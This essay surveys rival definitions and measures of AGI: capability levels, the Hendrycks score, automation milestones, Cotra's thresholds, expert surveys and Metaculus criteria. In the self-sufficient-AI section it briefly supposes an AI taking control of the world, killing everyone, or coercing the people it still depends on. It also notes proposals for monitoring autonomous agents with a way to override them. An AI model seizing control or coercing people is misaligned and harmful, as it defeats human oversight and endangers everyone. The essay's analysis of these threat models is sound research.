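In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to the two columns for generality. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how general it is. They propose five steps above zero: one task, a family of related tasks, several different domains, most human cognitive domains, and all of them. They place AlphaGo on the first step, a Waymo self-driving car on the second, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the third.

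A system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults on 45% of cognitive tasks, and is no better than an unskilled person on the rest, would be rated Emerging AGI because 45% is not "most". A system that was no better than an unskilled person at anything would get the same rating, even though the first system could transform several professions and the second would be nearly useless.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scale has the opposite weakness. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, notes that the DeepMind levels differ in how well a system must perform, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's differ in how many tasks it masters and how varied they are. But their scale doesn't tie "mastery" to a percentile, so it could mean the standard of a novice or of a surgeon. A useful description needs both a percentile and a share of tasks, as in "the 90th percentile on 45% of tasks", which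 again requires a list of tasks.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory on which most modern intelligence tests draw. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by giving people many kinds of test and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

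One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
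| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
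| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Within each domain, the points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, and one each for planning and adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adapting. Many of the tasks look trivial for a person. To test memory storage, for example, an evaluator might ask for an address mentioned earlier that day.

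In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only those two scores on their website. Scoring a new model takes work because their method is a set of task descriptions rather than a ready-made test. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different estimates.

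"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that its weights are also a matter of choice. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics made up half of the total instead of 30%, GPT-5 would score 68% and GPT-4 36%.

The score doesn't measure most of what Amodei means by powerful AI. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis couldn't score any higher in it. Reading, writing and calculating quickly earn only three of the ten points for speed, and both models already had those three. The other seven are for tasks like reacting to a picture or moving a mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying they wanted to measure human-level AI rather than its economic value.

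### What a score of 90% can hide

A system with full marks in nine of the ten equally weighted domains and zero in long-term memory storage would score 90% on the AGI scale. It might still be unable to work as an accountant, because if it learned the clients' names, the filing system and its manager's preferences on Monday, it would have forgotten them by Tuesday.

A system that scores 9 out of 10 in every domain gets a total of 90% and might be an excellent accountant. A system that is perfect except that it can't hear also gets 90%, and many deaf people have demanding jobs. Because the domains are weighted equally, deafness lowers the total as much as amnesia does. Hendrycks and colleagues give the amnesia example themselves and recommend publishing all ten results, not just the total.

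Others have tried to repair the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average with a family of averages that depend on an exponent, *p*. With each domain result written as a fraction between 0 and 1,

score = (average of the results, each raised to the power *p*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Smaller values penalise weak domains more heavily. For the accountant the formula reduces to 0.9^(1/*p*), which is 90% when *p* is 1, 81% when it is ½ and 59% when it is ⅕. The score approaches zero as *p* does. In that limit the measure is oddly sensitive, since raising memory from 0 to 1% would lift the total from 0 to 63%. The right exponent can't be derived mathematically, because it depends on how badly a weakness in one ability damages the others.

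*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes setting a minimum for each family of abilities and judging a system by its worst result in that family, rather than averaging across abilities. A system that fell below the minimum for memory would fail, however well it did on other abilities.

What should count as memory is also disputed. Suppose the accountant writes itself notes every evening and reads them every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. They have in mind models that put everything into a very long prompt, which is expensive and breaks down on work that takes days or weeks. But good notes would let the system recall an address from earlier that day, which is one of their own sample tasks. Under Morris and colleagues' principle that only capabilities matter, the notes should count if they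 work. I expect two graders to disagree about whether the notes count, and ten points depend on that judgment.

### Google DeepMind's testing plan

Google DeepMind followed up in 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), written by a team that included several people from the 2023 paper. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

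Their protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party checks the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, testers work out what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty and publish the ten results as a profile.

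The comparison group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. This group is much broader than the skilled adults used for comparison in 2023. In a sample of 1,000, the top 1% is ten people, who may include no surgeon or research mathematician. The 99th percentile here is therefore a lower standard for specialist work than the 2023 Virtuoso level. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

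A system that beats the median in all ten faculties meets a standard that well under half of the sample meets, because the people above the median differ from one faculty to the next. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is higher.

Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools built into it, because testing a bare model reveals little about how the product will perform. They acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. They also leave speed out of the ten faculties, since it depends partly on hardware, and recommend measuring it separately.

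This is still a plan, as the paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also say researchers still need to establish how a weakness in any one faculty affects real work.

### One claim, several verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) examines what happens when people apply rival definitions to the same claim. It sorts definitions into five families by what an AI must do to meet them: do tasks better than people, replace workers, reach a level on a scale like Google DeepMind's, match a full profile of human abilities, as in the Hendrycks score, or learn new skills efficiently, as Chollet proposes.

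The study rates each family of definitions high, partial or low on five criteria for how well it could settle public disputes. Can people turn the definition into a test whose result they would agree on? Does it require breadth, fixed in advance? Is it clear whether the system must be autonomous? Is the standard of comparison precise? Does the same rule give comparable results over time? The Hendrycks score and Chollet's definition rate best, each high on three criteria and partial on two. Google DeepMind's levels rate high on two and partial on three, and definitions based on replacing workers rate partial on all five. Definitions based on doing tasks better than people rate partial on one and low on four.

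Only definitions based on doing tasks better than people supported the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind's levels, the Hendrycks score and Chollet's definition did not support it, and definitions based on replacing workers could not be applied without evidence about jobs. The claim depends heavily on the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase too, but they require AI to match such an adult across the whole profile of cognitive abilities, while the claim requires AI to do better only on "many" tasks.

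This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, with no second rater, and the evidence about AI dates from 2024 and 2025. The only family of definitions that the claim satisfied is represented by a reconstruction, not a published definition. Both the reconstruction and the claim are loose, so this result is hardly surprising. Still, people do reason this way. Morris and colleagues cite Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the time were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks.

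### When someone needs a yes or no

A graded scale is useful for tracking progress, such as GPT-5's large improvement on GPT-4, without anyone having to decide whether either was AGI. It also lets people prepare for different problems at different times. Morris and colleagues associate Expert AGI with job losses. They expect the most extreme risks mainly from the Virtuoso level upward and consider human misuse the larger concern at lower levels.

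Grading AI by level doesn't prevent premature announcements, though. Every general level below Superhuman on Google DeepMind's scale has "AGI" in its name, so even the 2023 version of ChatGPT counted as a form of AGI. The research and consulting firm Forrester uses a different scale, with four stages, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026). It declared that the model Astra had reached the lowest stage, "competent AGI". Google DeepMind's second level is also called "Competent AGI" but has a different standard, so a reader who knows only the label could easily confuse the two.

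Contracts and laws raise a harder problem because they need a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a payment is due. Suppose two companies agree that a licence ends when an AI system reaches 90% on the Hendrycks score. One grader gives a system 91% and another gives it 88%, because they disagree about whether notes count as memory. The companies would need to agree beforehand on who grades the system, which tests they use, and what happens if the method changes. Even then, an AI accountant with poor memory could score high enough to end the licence.

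Setting a minimum for each ability would solve the problem in the accountant example. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes furthest in this direction, with numerical conditions for each level. To count as "Self-Improving AI", for example, a system must show improvement for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. The seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but both sides of a dispute can check whether a system meets it.

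Measurement errors add up when a system must meet many minimums. Suppose a system is good enough in all ten domains, but each test wrongly fails it 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A company about to lose valuable rights might welcome such a strict test, but it would be poorly suited to triggering safety precautions, because the system would probably be in use before it passed. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that a definition meant to trigger protection early can tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in one meant to settle whether AGI has arrived. A safety rule might therefore apply as soon as any one dangerous ability reaches its threshold.

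Lawmakers can also set several thresholds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest reviewing agents with little autonomy periodically and monitoring highly autonomous ones continuously, with a way to override them. Officials would still have to decide whether a system passes each threshold, but a wrong decision would place it one level too high or too low instead of switching every obligation on or off.

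## Milestones defined by the work AI can take over

Ability scales need a list of everything people can do, and researchers have not agreed on one. Some forecasters avoid this problem by naming a piece of work and asking whether AI could take it over. The work may be as broad as every job someone can do from home, or as narrow as programming at a single company.

### How long would an expert need?

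In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. The AI has no time limit. Ngo gives examples for six values of *t*.

| Time the expert has | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia, recognising objects in pictures |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
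| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, giving a legal opinion |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, developing a new app |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

He stops at a year because people can almost always split longer projects into parts. For superhuman systems, he adds a second number. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

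Ngo chose time because he thinks staying coherent over a long task is hard even for people, and because training AI on long tasks costs more and yields less data. But two tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. A commenter on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* had spent a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar (a laser distance sensor) would behave. He thought AI might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, also a month's work for a person, but that language models would never manage the lidar project. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but expected the gaps between them to be shorter than people would otherwise guess.

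Another commenter pointed out that becoming a surgeon takes much longer than a year, so a 1-year AGI might be able to do every existing profession and still be unable to learn a new one. Ngo's examples only partly address this objection. He estimates that becoming proficient in a new field takes a month, but hospitals require much more than proficiency from surgeons.

### The new colleague

Much of an employee's usefulness comes from knowing the employer. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-4 to a bright new hire five minutes into the job, who hasn't read the company's documents or talked to the team. He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company, learn its ways as a new employee does, message colleagues, use ordinary software, and spend weeks finishing a large project alone.

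He thought three things were missing in 2024: a way to give the model the background it needs for a job, the ability to use a computer as a person does, and the ability to think for longer. He estimated that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, which is equivalent to a few minutes of human thought.

The term "drop-in" describes how easily companies can adopt a system as well as what it can do. Companies have to rebuild their workflows to get much out of a weaker model, and Aschenbrenner suspects they will still be doing so when a system arrives that needs no rebuilding. The economic value of AI could then jump. An equally capable system that needed six months of custom software would not be a drop-in worker, though it would score just as highly on a scale of ability.

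By his definition, such systems could automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely, but he doesn't specify how well or at what price. Todd adds a price limit, requiring AI to do most economically important remote tasks for no more than a skilled person would cost. An obvious way to check whether AI meets these definitions is to test it on sample tasks. OpenAI's GDPval, built with the help of hundreds of experts, is a collection of realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that even a benchmark this careful is the wrong tool for predicting when AI will be able to do a job. Tasks that come with their own instructions leave out what a new hire spends the first month learning.

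### Five milestones with pass marks

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has largely stopped using the term AGI except as a loose name for a set of milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts how AI might automate its own development, defines five of them.

| Milestone | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Alone, and using 5% of an AI company's computing power, it is as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI |
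| Superhuman AI Researcher | Using 1% of the computing power, it chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best; it is also an Automated Coder |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
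| Artificial superintelligence | It could do the same, with a lead over the best human twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

The AI Futures Project judges each system as if it had appeared in late 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better tools. The order of its milestones follows from how the group thinks AI research works. Automating programming lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company has a limited number of chips to run them on, so extra programming helps less and less. Progress then depends on "research taste", the skill of picking directions and experiments and learning from the results. Once AI has that too, people no longer limit the pace of research.

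An earlier milestone from AI 2027, the "superhuman coder", was much stricter than the Automated Coder. It required an AI to match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, with 30 copies of each working 30 times as fast. The requirement for speed and copies resembles the scale clause in Amodei's definition of powerful AI, and the Automated Coder has no such requirement.

Nobody could check whether an AI meets the two superintelligence criteria, even though they look exact. The group measures a lead in standard deviations on a bell curve of all the researchers that the same hiring process might have produced, as if one could sample from parallel Earths. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, or about one in 740, a Superintelligent AI Researcher would have to be nine above the median, or roughly one in 9 billion billion. No such person has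 ever lived, so there is nobody to compare the AI with. The rule does supply the number that a simulation needs at this point.

TED-AI is a more practical idea, close to Aschenbrenner's remote worker but with numerical thresholds. Its hardware requirement is modest, since the system only has to do any 10% of remote jobs at once, not 95%, using half of the country's AI computing power. If 40 million Americans had jobs they could do remotely, the system would have to do the work of 4 million people, about a tenth of the 42 million workers at the low end of Amodei's scale clause.

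### Taking the people away

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder more plainly, as arriving when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has turned this kind of comparison into a general test of how far output would fall if all the people were removed from a sector of the economy.

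So far, removing people would always have cut output by 100%. Cotra's example in Planned Obsolescence is farming. If farmers had to give up their machines, yields would probably drop by well over 90%, but without farmers there would be no harvest, because no one would run the machines. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines each make the other more productive.

She names three thresholds. AI reaches *adequacy* in a sector when removing the people would no longer stop output completely, *parity* when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise without the people. AI has already reached supremacy in chess. A person paired with a chess program can draw against another program by deferring to their own program on every move, but the person contributes nothing.

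Cotra also has a threshold for full automation of AI research. She would count it as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and see its technical progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% figure pretty arbitrary.

Some invented numbers show how the thresholds relate. In each row, output is 100 with both people and AI.

| Output without people | Output without AI | Thresholds passed |
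|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | None |
| 5 | 60 | Adequacy |
| 30 | 20 | Adequacy, parity |
| 80 | 10 | Adequacy, parity, full automation |
| 110 | 10 | All four |

In the middle row, removing the people lowers output by 70 and removing the AI lowers it by 80, so AI has passed parity. It is far from full automation, which would require output of more than 75 without people.

The gap between parity and full automation could be very wide. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project guesses that AI will be speeding up a company's programming 20-fold when the Automated Coder arrives. Suppose the AI working alone is then only as productive as the engineers working without AI. Together they would produce 20 times as much as either would alone, so firing the engineers would cut output by 95%. Yet the group describes this milestone as the full automation of coding. The AI would have fully replaced only the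 work the engineers could have done without it, which by then would be a small part of what they do.

Full automation does not guarantee parity either. Suppose a company's output is 100 with both people and AI, 80 without people, and 90 without AI, perhaps because a shortage of chips limits research more than a shortage of workers does. Firing the staff lowers output by only 20%, which passes Cotra's 25% test, but the company would still rather keep its people than its AI. Cotra describes full automation as somewhat beyond parity, but this holds only where AI contributes a good deal.

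Cotra's test also sets no time limit. In the first week after a mass firing, training runs already under way would continue and progress might hardly slow. Cotra thinks that if AI agents had replaced all the researchers in early 2026, the agents would have become hopelessly stuck and progress would have stopped within weeks. She isn't certain, since tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might have made a little progress over several years. She expects adequacy to pass unnoticed because no company would hand over its research when AI could only just keep it going.

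Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which gives six milestones. Production covers everything physical that AI depends on, including chip factories, the makers of their equipment, and power plants. She picks these two areas because she expects them to determine the pace of progress in other areas. She argues that parity in research would in effect put millions of AI researchers to work on improving AI, instead of thousands of human ones, and that they would soon produce systems that could learn physical work from far less data. Supremacy in production would require such a wide range of physical skills that people would be worse than useless in any contest with a measurable physical result, including war.

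### AI that could outlive us

In January 2026, a few months before she set out these thresholds, Cotra proposed a single milestone, "self-sufficient AI". She defined it in Planned Obsolescence as a population of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and factories, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The robots would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and find substitutes as materials ran short. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had defined AGI similarly in 2025.

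The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI might be able to run power plants while people still run all of them. Cotra is comfortable with this because she expects companies throughout the chip industry to automate as soon as they can. Anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her about the future.

She chose the milestone because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But AI might take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, so she doesn't recommend waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

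Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubts that AI will soon be self-sufficient. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he debates the question with Cotra, who thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Most of his reasons concern robots' physical limits. Robots can dance, but they lack the sense of touch needed to pick something up without crushing it. A prototype may cost a million dollars and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee also argues that even good robots spread slowly. In about 2020 he visited a company whose sidewalk delivery robots already worked well, and six years later they still weren't everywhere.

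Cotra replies that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, and she thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. She also thinks very capable AI could bypass humanoid robots by directing laboratory work on tiny self-replicating machines.

Lee's best argument may be that much of what semiconductor workers know is not written down. He thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on exactly that knowledge, and that a system that learns quickly could work out the rest by trial and error. Trial and error requires time for failed attempts, which the system might not have if its own power supply depended on what it was trying to repair.

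He also expects the last 1% of many jobs to stay human. A specialised machine does nearly all the work, and somebody carries the parts to it or fixes it when it jams. Those people can't all live in one place, since a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. Cotra's weaker versions of the milestone allow for this by counting the people AI would still need. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI could perhaps get by with people it had coerced or won over. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, even with millions of robots.

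Cotra and Lee disagree about robot hands, repair bills and tacit knowledge, and hardly at all about what the term means. Their argument is better than most arguments about AGI because people can investigate all three subjects.

### A narrow system could be enough

AI could automate its own research without having most of the properties on Amodei's list. It would have to write code and choose good experiments, but it could be very bad at biology, writing novels and working with video. Todd thinks this could happen before AI can do most other jobs, and Aschenbrenner thinks the automated researchers would then remove the obstacles to automating everything else. Anyone watching for all six of Amodei's properties might therefore miss the automation of AI research, even if it led to the last few.

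The removal test is also more useful in a chip shortage, which could disqualify a brilliant model under Amodei's definition by limiting how many copies can run. If a company employed 3,000 researchers and could run 50,000 copies of the model, those copies might well replace the researchers and so meet Cotra's test, which doesn't require counting copies. Self-sufficiency is a much more demanding milestone, since a country of geniuses in a datacenter could exist for years before it could do without human miners and electricians.

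Tying a milestone to a consequence is risky because the consequence may not follow. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, full automation of AI research sometimes leads to superintelligence within months, and sometimes progress stalls until more computing power is available. With the group's median settings and better research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. Todd suggests that people who don't believe in such a feedback loop, and expect revenue and computing power to drive progress, should watch for the drop-in remote worker instead. Amodei's list doesn't depend on either theory of what drives progress.

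### Who could find out?

No company will fire its technical staff to find out whether AI could do their work. It could give one project to AI for a few months and compare it with a similar project that kept its people. But staff elsewhere would still be maintaining the systems both projects relied on, so the company would learn little about how it would manage without any technical staff.

The AI Futures Project first used time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, as a substitute, but found that nobody knows what length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. In summer 2026 it gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. This speedup is closer to the milestone but harder to observe. The estimates it cites for the current speedup range from 1.04 times, the low end of a METR study, to 4 times, from a survey of Anthropic's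 staff. The group suspects that the staff overestimate.

Better data would have to come from the companies, which know who wrote what, which experiments AI proposed and how often people had to step in. Researchers at Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI have proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, according to Import AI. Production would be easier to study from outside. Cotra wants someone to record what people do and what machines do across the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories. Governments already collect employment figures for many of these industries, though a headcount doesn't show which workers are still necessary.

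## Surveys and forecasting questions: how wording moves the date

Forecasters have predicted dates for many of these milestones, and changing a question's wording can move the predicted date by decades. The clearest evidence comes from a survey in which AI researchers answered two questions that sound almost identical.

### "Every task" and "all occupations"

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called it the most recent large survey of experts.

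One question, about "high-level machine intelligence", received 1,714 answers. Such intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another question, about "full automation of labor", received 774 answers. An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and labor is fully automated once all occupations are fully automatable. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and excluded anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

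| Year of survey | High-level machine intelligence, 50% likely by | Full automation of labor, 50% likely by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together in 2023, at 2027 and 2037. The large gap at 50% also appeared in the first survey, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which 352 researchers put full automation more than a century away.

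These dates come from an average across respondents, not from a typical respondent's answer. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. A minority who expect a very long wait can make that year considerably later.

The forecasts also put full automation after high-level machine intelligence, although it should come no later. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation.

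### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know. They point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations also came at the end of a sequence. Respondents had already given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just spent a minute thinking about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. (The most popular category for that last job, with 91 answers, was computing and mathematics, the respondents' own line of work.)

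In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more possible explanations. People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", and they may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. The second seems quite likely, because even Sarma and colleagues, who had more time to read the full automation question than the respondents did, describe it as requiring economic deployment, which its wording rules out.

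Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks what the researchers think the decades between the two dates will look like. Taken literally, the dates imply that AI will do everything better and more cheaply than people, including AI research, yet some occupations won't be fully automated for another two generations. Probably few respondents had such a world in mind. But the survey assigned topics at random, so the gap is between groups of respondents and doesn't show that any individual held both views.

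The gap between the two dates shows that respondents' answers depended little on a settled view of the future. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years, whereas the date for high-level machine intelligence moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The gap doesn't measure how long companies will take to adopt AI, since neither question is about adoption, and it doesn't show which date is closer to the truth.

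This counts against the hope that capability-based definitions will fix forecasting, because both of these definitions are capability-based. They fail because each respondent has to decide alone what "every task" and "all occupations" include.

### Asking for a year or a probability

The form of the question can change the forecast date even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. They asked the other half for the probability within each of three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers imply a 50% chance within 17 years, or by about 2040, while the second group's imply 34 years, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both groups equal weight, and nobody knows which form is more accurate.

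The survey's forecasts for specific tasks are not fully consistent with its broad ones either. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. Grace and colleagues report a combined forecast of 17 years for wiring a new house and 27 years for solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The second forecast pointed to 2050, three years after 2047, when machines were expected to be better than people at every task. Only about 250 people gave estimates for each task, so chance may explain a difference this small. The 2047 and 2116 dates are best read as a record of what researchers thought in 2023.

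Surveys from different years can use the same abbreviation for different thresholds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses HLMI for "human-level machine intelligence", reached when machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Other surveys use HLMI for "high-level machine intelligence", which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A chart that plotted both as "HLMI" would make a change of definition look like a change of opinion.

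### How a forecasting platform defines AGI

Metaculus, an online platform that scores its users' predictions, has to decide how each question turned out, so each one needs resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling it. Surveys don't need these criteria because nobody who runs one has to decide later whether a condition such as "every task" was met.

Metaculus's best-known AGI question dates from January 2020. It was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* (Metaculus) and now has the more modest title *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). A companion question is about the first "general AI system", and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy of its text from March 2026. Each question has four conditions, all of which a single system must meet.

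| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt |
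| Learning or physical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The system must also be more than a bundle of specialised programs. It should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or report on its progress in the game.

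These conditions are far more concrete than "most cognitive tasks", but deciding whether a system has met them still takes some judgement. Under its original text, the Metaculus question resolves after either a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could meet the criteria. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote on it.

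### Where the criteria drift

The concrete conditions have become harder to check. The weaker question relies on the Loebner Prize, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, resolved as "Ambiguous". As first written, the SAT condition also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. That limit made sense in 2020 as a way to exclude a program that had memorised the test, but a company that trains on much of the public internet would struggle to prove that its model had seen so few. No company needs its chatbot to master an old Atari game, so a model might be able to do it for years before anyone checked.

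A different problem with the Turing test is that it measures how well a system imitates a human. A system that answers instantly, knows every field and openly admits to being an AI would fail, although none of those traits makes it less capable.

A question's criteria can also change while its title stays the same. An older version of *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the companion question on another forecasting site, also required the system to score at least 75% in every subject of the exam set. Removing that rule made the milestone easier to reach, because high scores in some subjects can now make up for low scores in others.

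All eight conditions involve fairly short tasks, so a system could meet every one and still be unable to run a project for two weeks. AI could also replace most office workers before any robot can assemble the Ferrari, which would leave the conditions unmet. Users may therefore ignore the detailed criteria and forecast their own idea of AGI. If they do, the criteria are little help in interpreting the forecasts.

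The forecast history suggests that the question's exact terms matter. In July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, users expected weakly general AI in January 2026. The question was still open after that month ended. Its median forecast was October 2027 as of late October 2025, June 2028 at one point in 2026, and 3 September 2027 by the middle of that year, when the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

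The median for the companion question, which asks about the harder milestone, moved from June 2033 in late October 2025 to 8 November 2030 in mid-2026, with a middle half from March 2028 to October 2036. That is a shift of more than two and a half years, while the forecast for the easier milestone came forward by about six weeks over the same months. Perhaps the date of the easier one now depends less on what AI can do than on whether anyone will run the tests.

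Metaculus users also forecast how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI, and their median in mid-2026 was 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians don't add exactly like this, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, forecasters don't expect AI to become "general", as Metaculus defines it, before it becomes superintelligent.

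### A panel that votes on AGI

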